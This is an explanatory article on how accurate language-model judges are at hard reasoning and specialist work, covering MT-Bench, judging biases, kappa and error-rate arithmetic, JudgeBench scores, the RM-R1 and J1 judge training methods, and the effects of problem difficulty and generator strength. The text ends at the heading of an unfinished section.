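# Language models as judges of hard reasoning and specialist work

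## What a model judge is and how its accuracy is measured

A model judge is a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores, compares or accepts written output, usually from other language models. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Its main advantage is that it costs less than hiring qualified people. Testing models on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing them) can produce thousands of long answers, which take people a long time to read. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they give a correct answer a lower score if its wording differs from the reference. Developers also use judges to choose the best of several answers and to provide the scores used to train a model. Judging errors therefore directly affect how models are ranked and what they learn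 in training.

### From prompt to verdict

The judge receives a prompt containing instructions, the original question and one or more answers. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis, followed by a whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, which a program can extract from the reply. Whoever sets up the judge may add a reference answer (a correct answer or model solution for comparison) or a rubric (a written list of criteria, sometimes with points). Some developers change more than the prompt. Apple's evaluation agent gives an existing judge search and code tools, and INSPECTOR takes scores from a small model's hidden states (the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its written output.

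Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the procedure as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. Judging one candidate is called pointwise, and the result is typically a score or a verdict of correct or incorrect. In pairwise judging, the judge decides which of two candidates is better. Judging three or more together is called listwise. For example, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, showed each judge eight answers to a clinician's question at once and asked for a strict ranking from best to worst, along with scores from 0 to 5 on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

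Eight answers make 28 possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. Pointwise judging needs fewer judgments, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that it can miss small differences between two answers and that absolute scores may shift when the judge model changes. To compare results from different formats, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) treats the answer with the higher score or better rank as the judge's choice and counts how often that choice matches the reference label.

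### The MT-Bench result

Much of the early credibility of model judges came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues built it to test whether a strong model could replace people in rating chatbots. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of comparisons and two humans agreed with each other in 81%, where chance agreement would be 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, and chance agreement would be 33%.

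The 85% agreement figure is based on only 859 of 1,343 votes because it excludes ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The people were stating a preference between chat answers, which is a different task from finding the error in a derivation.

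In the same paper, GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing the answers to each in both orders, and passed an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6, though it often repeated a mistake from the answers it was grading. Failures fell to 3, the best result, when GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate session and its solution was added to the judge's prompt as a reference. GPT-4 wrote that reference itself, so the reference could have been wrong. GPT-4 solved one elementary problem when it saw the question alone, but still misjudged the answers. Twenty trials with a 2023 model can't establish an error rate for current judges, but they do suggest that a model able to solve a problem may still grade it incorrectly.

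### Position, length and self-preference

Some judging errors have nothing to do with the difficulty of the question. A judge with position bias tends to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge with length bias, or verbosity bias, tends to favour longer answers even when they are no better. A judge with self-preference bias tends to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants.

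Testers measure position bias by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the verdict stays the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested a small open model, Qwen 3 4B. Its verdict stayed the same in about 83% of cases when it answered at once and 91% when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, the figures were 74% and 83%. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes much of the position effect. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a related bias in pointwise judging, where judges tend to prefer score options at particular places in the rubric's list. Swapping the answers does not correct this bias.

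Self-preference is harder to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Ansari and colleagues accounted for this by comparing the rank that a model's own judge gave an answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave the same answer. All eight judges, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 positions on average. Because the other judges were also models, the comparison shows that judges favor their own answers but not whose ranking a clinician would endorse. On hard problems, a judge that picks its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own wrong answer with how often it picks a similarly wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess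 as self-preference.

### Accuracy, chance and kappa

Researchers test a judge against ground-truth labels, which come from an answer key, from running a program, or from experts. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match those labels. In a pairwise test without ties, random guessing gets 50% on average, so the roughly 57% that a GPT-4o judge scored on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of hard pairs, is only about 7 points above that baseline. The baseline also depends on how verdicts are scored when the judge sees each pair in both orders. If the tester averages accuracy over the two orders, a judge that always picks the first answer gets exactly 50%. If the tester requires the right choice in both orders, that judge gets zero and random guessing gets 25%.

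Chance is less obvious when one label dominates. Two graders who each pass nine answers in ten will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. By chance, the two graders would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so $p_e$ is 0.82. If they agree on 90% of the answers, κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On the customary Landis–Koch scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) uses for labels on US court opinions, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

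Kappa can also mislead. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed on 92.6% of their annotations, yet κ was only 0.067, because almost every item was labelled "correct" and the formula therefore attributed nearly all the agreement to chance. The low κ is little evidence that the experts were guessing. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) also object to testing judges with kappa. They argue that when the truth is known, the test should measure whether the judge matches it, so correcting for chance agreement between two raters is unnecessary. That seems right for an answer key, but when the labels are people's opinions, kappa is still useful if read alongside the raw agreement.

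### Two error rates, and what an approval is worth

Accuracy does not distinguish between accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one, though the two mistakes can have very different consequences. The true positive rate (sensitivity in medical statistics) is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, and the true negative rate (specificity) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of zero, yet its accuracy is 80% on a test where 80% of the answers are correct. Collot and colleagues recommend averaging the two rates, which they call balanced accuracy. The judge that accepts everything then scores 50%, whatever the mix of answers.

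The share of answers that are correct affects how likely an approved answer is to be correct, but it doesn't affect either rate. Suppose a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones is given 100 answers.

| | 80 answers correct | 20 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 72 | 18 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 95% | 53% |
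| Judge's accuracy | 88% | 82% |

The judge is the same in both columns and its accuracy barely changes, yet almost half of its approvals in the second column are mistakes. The generator (the model that wrote the answers) gets fewer answers right on harder tasks, so the judge's approvals become less trustworthy even if its skill stays the same. Its skill may well decline too, since wrong answers to hard questions can be harder to spot. If the true negative rate fell to 60%, the judge would accept 32 wrong answers and 18 correct ones, so only 36% of its approvals would be right.

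The same arithmetic distorts the score that the generator receives. The judge in the table accepts 76 answers when 80 are correct and 34 when 20 are, so it slightly underrates a strong generator and greatly overrates a weak one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, advocate a correction that goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

$$\text{true share correct} = \frac{\text{share accepted} + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

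The tester estimates the two rates, TPR and TNR, from a sample that people have also labelled. For the weak generator, the formula gives (0.34 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.20, which is the right figure. This corrects the average but can't identify which 16 of the 34 accepted answers are wrong, which someone who wants to use the answers needs to know.

It also needs a judge with some ability to detect errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a deployed judge checking AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. At that detection rate, a reported defect rate of 10% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on how often the judge raises false alarms, and a reported rate of zero would give no information about the true rate.

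### When the experts disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on which answers are correct, or have some rule for settling disputes. In much professional work, experts disagree, which limits how well a judge's agreement with them can measure its accuracy. Suppose two experts each give the right yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time and err independently. They will agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge that never errs will agree with each expert only 90% of the time, and a judge that scores higher against one of them probably reproduces some of that expert's mistakes.

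For this reason, researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares its judges with a human-to-human κ of 0.801. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge reached κ = 0.77 against the experts' combined labels on whether a submission relied on memorised material, while pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Such results show that the judge could replace an expert about as well as another expert could, but not that their shared opinion is correct. The same limit applies to the 85% and 81% from MT-Bench, because a judge that tends to side with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen person more often than two people agree with each other, even if it notices nothing they missed.

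A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how the tester combines several opinions into one label. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert gets easier with every expert added to the panel. The amount of disagreement also varies within a single task. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found only modest agreement between annotators on some of its criteria, and concluded that the judge's agreement with people should be interpreted separately for each criterion.

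### Hard reasoning and specialist work

The question of whether judges stay accurate beyond ordinary chat has two parts, one about hard reasoning and one about specialist work. In hard reasoning, such as a difficult mathematics problem or a long program, a right answer exists but is hard to check. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, the judge scores a single student's solution against a reference answer and a rubric, and has to notice a missing step or a false inference in an argument that may read smoothly. An answer key or a test program can settle many such cases, so when the judge disagrees with the label, the judge is usually wrong.

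In specialist work, practitioners set the standard. A doctor judges whether medical advice is safe and useful for a particular patient, without an answer key that lists the acceptable replies. When a model judge disagrees with an expert's label, the model may lack knowledge, the expert may have made a mistake, or both views may be defensible. A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish these cases. Hard reasoning and specialist work overlap, since some diagnoses have one right answer and partial credit for a proof depends on the marker's conventions. Still, running code can settle a disputed calculation, whereas lawyers have to decide whether a letter to a client is too blunt.

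## JudgeBench: choosing between two answers to hard problems

*JudgeBench*, by Sijun Tan and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Washington University in St. Louis, tests judges on 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the judge has to pick the correct one. Because the questions have known answers, researchers can score a judge without asking for anyone's opinion. Tan and colleagues wanted an alternative to the human votes behind tests such as MT-Bench, because people who can't easily check an answer may favour the one that is longer or sounds more plausible.

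### Building the pairs

The questions come from existing datasets. The knowledge questions are college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, including physics, chemistry and law, and gives up to ten options per question. LiveBench supplies logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench supplies programming problems from contest sites. Each dataset comes with a program that can check an answer, for example by comparing the chosen letter with the key.

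The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times. They discarded questions that it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one for the rest. Of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions they tried, 347 gave mixed results. They reasoned that a model that only sometimes gets a question right will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

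A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared the answers to the knowledge, logic and mathematics questions with the key. The researchers dropped any answer on which GPT-4o-mini and the checking program disagreed. This removed answers that the program had marked wrong only because of their formatting. In one case, GPT-4o chose the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi" instead of the required "IIIII". The final set has 154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding pairs.

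JudgeBench uses one model to write both answers in a pair, which removes most of the help that a judge could get from style. If a strong model had written the correct answers and a weak model the wrong ones, a judge could do well by choosing the more fluent text. A judge could also be swayed by a preference for its own writing. The average lengths are almost identical too, at 562 tokens (word fragments) for correct answers and 561 for incorrect ones. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) found that always picking the longer answer was right only 46.7% of the time. Some cues may remain, since a failed derivation can contradict itself, but noticing a contradiction is a legitimate part of judging.

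Each judge compares every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it switches to the other answer, the pair counts as an error. Tan's team used a random baseline of 50%, the expected score for a judge that picks an answer at random and keeps it when the order changes. A judge that guesses afresh each time would be expected to score 25%, so a score near 50% can come from a judge that has some ability to identify the correct answer but often switches answers when the order changes.

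### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o scored 50.9% when prompted only for a verdict, and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first and then compare the two candidates with it. The researchers then tested other models with this second prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, the best result for a general-purpose model. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, scored highest. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 65.7%, DeepSeek-R1 73.1% and o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, 80.9%. Most models trained specifically as judges did badly. One of them, PandaLM, scored 13.1%, largely because it declared a tie in 479 of 700 judgments.

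The gains were uneven across subjects. At its highest setting, o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right, about 90% of the reasoning pairs and 88% of the mathematics pairs, but only 68% of the knowledge pairs. Reasoning probably helps most when the judge can work out the answer from the question, and less when it lacks a fact it needs.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several answers, usually four. On mathematics, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1% and GPT-4.1 scored 65.2%. On factual questions, Gemini scored 65.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9%.

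The same paper's table of JudgeBench scores continues the upward trend into 2025. It repeats the earlier figures for GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and adds 75.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78.4% for the judge from *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Differences of a few points between these scores mean little. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also required the right choice in both orders but measured DeepSeek-R1 at 68.9%, about four points below the original figure. With only 350 pairs, sampling error alone is about four points either way for a judge that scores 80%.

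*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, has the largest set of results for 2026 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels on 96.4% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Scoring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Both orders | *JudgeBench* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | Both orders | *JudgeBench* |
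| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | Both orders | *JudgeBench* |
| o3-mini (high) | 80.9% | Both orders | *JudgeBench* |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | One judgment | Norman and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | One judgment | Norman and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | One judgment | Norman and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | One judgment | Norman and colleagues |

GPT-4o appears twice because the scoring changed. Norman and colleagues took only one judgment per pair, so judges weren't penalized for changing their verdict when the answers were swapped, and GPT-4o scored ten points higher than in the original test. The size of this effect depends on the judge. Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge was right on 69% of pairs in one order and 73% in the other, but on only 60% in both orders. The effect is smaller for a very accurate judge. If Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 96.4% of the time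 in each order, it would be right in both on at least 92.8% of pairs.

Cohen's kappa, which Norman and colleagues also report, gives another reason to treat the 96.4% with some caution. It is 0.841 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, which puts Claude ahead. If the correct answers are split evenly between the two positions, these kappas correspond to about 92% and 94% agreement, so the accuracy figure seems to leave out some verdicts that kappa includes. Depending on the measure, the best judges of early 2026 got about 13 to 28 of the 350 pairs wrong, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer keys. With so few errors, the best judges are hard to tell apart, although GPT-5.4 and several other 2026 models still had plenty of room to improve.

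The progress barely shows on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the human votes on 83.2% of comparisons and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.9%. On JudgeBench, the same two models were 30 points apart. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with chat preferences could easily pick one that does poorly on hard problems. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth of the 21 models on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

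### Why reasoning before the verdict helps

A judge that gives its verdict immediately has to find the error with the limited computation it does before writing its first word. If it writes out its working first, each step can build on earlier ones, so it can redo a calculation and compare the result with both answers. Within a single model, o3-mini, the JudgeBench score rose with reasoning effort, from 70.6% at low to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

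A larger model may not be a much better judge if it has no room to reason. Nandakishore limited two Qwen3 judges to 64 tokens of output, enough to give a verdict but not to work out a solution. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.1% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 61.5%. But on RewardBench, an older and easier set of preferred and rejected answers covering chat, safety and reasoning, the smaller model scored 77.8% and the larger one 86.8%.

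Jayarao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without explicit reasoning. They kept the model and the prompt the same and switched the reasoning on or off. They also tried other ways to help the judge when reasoning was off. The table gives their results for the 4-billion-parameter model on two parts of RewardBench, with every pair of answers judged in both orders.

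| Set-up | Reasoning pairs | Safety pairs | Computation on reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit reasoning | 77.1% | 84.2% | 1.0× |
| Seven labelled examples in the prompt | 79.2% | 91.7% | 8.7× |
| Rubric | 78.5% | 95.3% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 90.0% | 1.6× |
| Explicit reasoning | 96.1% | 87.7% | 2.5× |

Explicit reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points on the reasoning pairs and took two and a half times the computation. Seven examples took far more computation and added two points. A reference answer closed almost half the gap, probably because it left the judge less to work out. On safety questions, where the judge has to apply a policy about what a model should refuse, a rubric worked better than free reasoning. Reasoning also helped little when the model was too weak. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the 0.6-billion-parameter version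 scored 44.5% without reasoning and 46.6% with it, both below chance.

These gains may not be as large on JudgeBench. The RewardBench reasoning pairs are much easier, and the strongest models already scored up to 97% on them in 2024. Tan's team suspected that the scores were so high partly because developers had trained reward models on some of the same data.

Reward models, which developers train to give each answer a number, can also do well, usually without explaining their scores. In 2024 the best one that Tan's team tested scored 64.3% on JudgeBench. In Nandakishore's test a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 76.4% with only 8 billion parameters. Because it scores each answer separately, swapping the order almost never changed its choice, so its score should be similar under the stricter rule. A small model can apparently learn to recognise many wrong answers without writing anything,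 though we can't tell from the score alone which features of the answers it relies on.

### Training judges to reason: RM-R1 and J1

General reasoning models are trained to solve problems, and they judge well largely as a side effect. RM-R1 and J1 are attempts to train models specifically to judge, using reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits judging because the program can check the model's choice when the better answer in a pair is already known.

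Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 in two stages. First they had a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write out reasons for preferring the better answer in about 8,700 pairs, and trained their own model to imitate these explanations. This step is called distillation. They then used reinforcement learning on a larger set of chat, code and mathematics pairs. For a question and two answers, together written x, the judge writes a judgment j that ends in a choice, and the reward depends only on that choice:

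$$R(x, j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the choice matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training algorithm samples several judgments of the same pair of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound, so a judge that picks the right answer for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that finds the actual error.

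RM-R1's prompt has the model first classify the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, the model writes and applies a weighted rubric. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. Chen and colleagues tested these parts separately on RewardBench, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 86.3% on the reasoning pairs. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, which alone raised the score to 94.4%. Adding the rubrics and the classification step brought it to 96.3%. Distillation, which trained the model to imitate a stronger model's explanations, then raised the average over all subjects from 90.8% to 91.4% but lowered the reasoning score to 95.2%.

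They also trained the same Qwen model on the same data to give only the verdict. It averaged 77.4% over three benchmarks, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. The gap was only half a point on RewardBench and widest, at seven points, on RMB. This comparison is fairer than one between unrelated models, and it shows a benefit of a few points from reasoning when both judges are trained. The RM-R1 version that scored 78.4% on JudgeBench had a further advantage because it started from a model already trained on 800,000 examples, many of them DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

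J1, a judge model from Meta, was trained without human labels. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 training pairs, 5,000 from mathematics problems and 17,000 from real user requests. For mathematics, the worse answer in each pair was an attempt that missed the known solution. User requests have no answer key, so they had a model alter each request and answer the altered version. That answer fit the original request badly, so it served as the worse one. The judge earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. In one variant, it had to be correct with the two answers shown in both orders.

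Under the both-orders rule, this training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge from 32.3% to 42.0% on JudgeBench, or to 45.4% with the consistency reward. The 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 48.6% to 60.0%. Both stayed below DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model with no special training as a judge. Longer reasoning alone was evidently not enough to improve judging. DeepSeek had trained the same kind of 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate R1's long reasoning, and that model scored 46.0%, slightly below the original Llama.

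Some of the small judge's weakness came from comparing the two answers directly. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to score each answer separately, the order could no longer affect it, so it ranked the correct answer higher in 57.7% of pairs, compared with 42.0% for direct comparison. At 70 billion parameters, both formats gave 60.0%. The scoring rule also understates J1's performance in the table by Xu and colleagues, which lists the 8-billion-parameter J1 at 42.0% and two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 at 60.3% and 67.7%. J1 averaged about 57% over the two orders, so part of that gap may come from the rule rather than the training.

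### Limits of the test

One of the two answers in JudgeBench is always right, which makes the task easier than most real judging. A judge that finds a mistake in one answer can choose the other without reading it. It can also find where the two solutions diverge and check only that step. Real judges often have to decide whether a single answer is correct, and on hard problems every candidate may be wrong. JudgeBench gives no true negative rate, so a score of 96% doesn't show how many wrong answers the judge would accept if it saw them alone. In Xu and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 75.4% when it compared the answers but 66.9% when it scored them one at a time, and even the second figure depended only on which answer got the higher score.

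A judge can also succeed by solving the problem and choosing the answer that agrees with its own result. The prompts for RM-R1 and for the main JudgeBench results include roughly this instruction. For a multiple-choice question, the judge then needs only the final letter of each answer. The labels also depend on the final result, so a response that reaches the right letter through faulty reasoning counts as correct. JudgeBench therefore measures something close to problem-solving ability. In a comparison by Tan's team, four models' judging scores were within seven points of their scores for solving the same problems. JudgeBench doesn't test whether a judge can find a gap in a long argument that has no short answer to compare.

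The difficulty of the pairs also depends on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The researchers kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong, so nearly all of the pairs will be easy for a model that can solve nearly all of those questions. Some of the rise since 2024 may also come from newer models having been trained on the questions, which have been public since October of that year.

Researchers can repeat the procedure with a stronger generator. Tan's team did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 270 pairs. The model judged 44.8% of these correctly, compared with 64.3% of the GPT-4o pairs. But it gave a mix of right and wrong answers to only 233 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, down from 347 with GPT-4o. As models improve, a harder version of JudgeBench will need harder questions as well as new answers.

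Newer benchmarks suggest that judges still have difficulty elsewhere. On CodeJudgeBench, which tests how well models judge generated code, Xu and colleagues measured 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65.8% for the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, about 9 and 13 points below the two models' JudgeBench scores. The ranking changed too, with another reasoning judge, RRM, reaching 76.3%. These models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on 3,808 tasks in which a model has to call a series of software tools, with later calls depending on earlier ones. On the hard tasks, judges of all sizes levelled off at 77 to 82% when they had no correct solution to compare with.

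## How accuracy changes with the difficulty of the task and the strength of the models

A judge's score on a benchmark such as JudgeBench depends on how hard the questions are, how capable the model that wrote the answers is, and how capable the judge is. A single score can't separate these three factors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied them one at a time in *Variation in Verification*. They tested verifiers, which are judges that only label answers correct or incorrect.

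### Separating difficulty, generator and verifier

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Every model served as both generator and verifier. The 12 datasets contain 2,347 mathematics problems (from school word problems to olympiad questions), 1,196 questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 language reasoning problems (such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a passage). Every problem has a known answer, and a response counts as correct if its final result matches it.

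Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The difficulty score of a problem x is the average success rate over the set of generators 𝒢:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} p_G(x)$$

Here $p_G(x)$ is the share of generator G's attempts that were correct, so a high score means an easy problem. The models got a problem with d = 0.2 right 20% of the time on average.

The verifier received the problem and one answer, without a reference. It wrote out its reasoning, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. For each problem and generator, the researchers chose eight answers, four right and four wrong where possible. They reported the true positive rate, the true negative rate and their average (balanced accuracy).

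### Harder problems lead judges to reject correct answers

As problems became harder, verifiers mainly became more likely to reject correct answers. The true positive rate fell steadily in all three subjects, while the true negative rate showed no clear trend.

This is probably because verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. A verifier that gets the wrong result will reject a correct answer. It will usually reject an incorrect answer too, because two wrong results seldom match, which may be why its true negative rate holds up. To test whether solving mistakes explain the wrongful rejections, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini the answer key and had it search GPT-4o's verification reasoning for such mistakes. On hard problems, it found mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. This leaves most of them unexplained, and the count relies on a model judge.

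A verifier that judges an answer by comparing it with its own can score below chance when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, so its true positive rate is zero. A generator's wrong answer matches the verifier's choice about half the time, so the true negative rate is 50% and balanced accuracy is only 25%. With ten options, the same verifier would reject eight in nine wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy would be 44%. Verifiers fell below 50% on the hardest language reasoning problems, some of which have three options.

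Zhou and colleagues also tested two Qwen3 models with explicit reasoning switched on. Like the other models, these recognised correct answers better on easier problems, but they also caught more errors on those problems. Since many current judges are reasoning models, difficulty probably affects both how often they reject correct answers and how often they miss errors.

### Why a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch

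In mathematics, a Qwen2.5-72B verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared the generators, the models that wrote the solutions, on the same problems, each of which every generator had got wrong at least once, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain the gap. In all three subjects, nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. The share of correct solutions accepted was mostly above 70% and rose only modestly with stronger generators.

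A stronger generator's errors can be harder for a verifier to catch. Suppose the task is to add up all the solutions of |x − 3| = 5, which are 8 and −2, so the answer is 6. A weak generator might write x = 5 + 3 = 7, which a verifier can catch by redoing the addition. A stronger generator wouldn't make that mistake. If it goes wrong, it is more likely to write x − 3 = 5, find x = 8, confirm that |8 − 3| = 5, and answer 8. Redoing the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this error, because the arithmetic is correct and the solution instead omits the case x − 3 = −5.

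A verifier that only checks whether each line follows from the one before will find no error. To catch the mistake, it has to solve the problem independently and consider the second case. If it misses that case too, it will also get 8, which seems to confirm the wrong answer. Current models would solve this equation easily, but an overlooked case in an olympiad problem can mislead a verifier in the same way.

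Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern in individual solutions, then looked for it on a larger scale by having GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. Wrong answers from stronger generators had fewer of these faults. Mistakes in the answer keys may also account for some of the decline in error detection. The key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model disagrees with it than when a weak model does. If the key is wrong, a verifier that rightly accepts the model's answer is counted as missing an error.

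Judges are less useful for filtering a strong generator's answers because they catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a weak generator gets 40% of its answers right, a strong one gets 80% right, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from both. If the judge rejects 68% of the weak generator's errors, 66% of the answers it accepts will be correct, up from 40%. If it rejects 17% of the strong generator's errors, the share of correct answers rises only from 80% to 82%.

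Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from two Gemma 2 models on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. Filtering narrowed the 27-billion-parameter model's lead over the 9-billion-parameter model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

### What a stronger judge adds

Across all problems, verifiers that solved more problems also judged better, and the relationship was nearly linear. It looked different when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty.

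On medium problems, which the models solved 40 to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, with success rates of 10 to 30%, it rose at first and then levelled off at about 65%. Among the stronger verifiers, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged almost equally well. On hard problems in the other two subjects, solving ability made almost no difference.

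A model can solve a problem and still misjudge answers to it. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about ten points. A judge that always solved the problem first and rejected any answer that differed from its own would have caught nearly every wrong answer. These verifiers must sometimes have been misled by the solutions they were checking, as GPT-4 was in Zheng and colleagues' early test.

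These results suggest that judging won't automatically become more reliable as judges and generators improve together. A better judge can solve more of a fixed set of problems, so it has a better chance of finding errors. But a better generator makes fewer obvious errors, and people then give it harder problems, which may also be at the limit of what the judge can do. When Zhou and colleagues replaced a Qwen2.5-7B filter with GPT-4o, they gained little on strong generators' answers or on very easy and very hard problems. In these cases, neither filter raised the share of correct answers by more than about ten points. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates will have changed.

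Labels from people can correct a judge's average error, as in the formula that Lee and colleagues advocate, but the judge saves less labeling when it is no better than the model it evaluates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that in this case, every correction method still needs at least half as many ground-truth labels as an evaluation without a judge. This limit often applies to new models, which may be better than any judge available to test them.

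### Whether a judge needs to know the answer

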